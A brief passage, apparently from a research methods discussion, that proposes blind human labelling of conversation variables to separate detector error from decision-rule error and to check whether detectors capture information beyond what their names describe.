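To separate the two kinds of error, researchers could have people label the variables in a sample of conversations, without seeing the detectors' output, and run the rule on those labels. Differences between the labels and the detectors' output would measure variable error, and the rule's mistakes on the human labels would measure rule error. If the rule did worse with the human labels than with the detectors' output, the detectors would be supplying information that their names don't describe.
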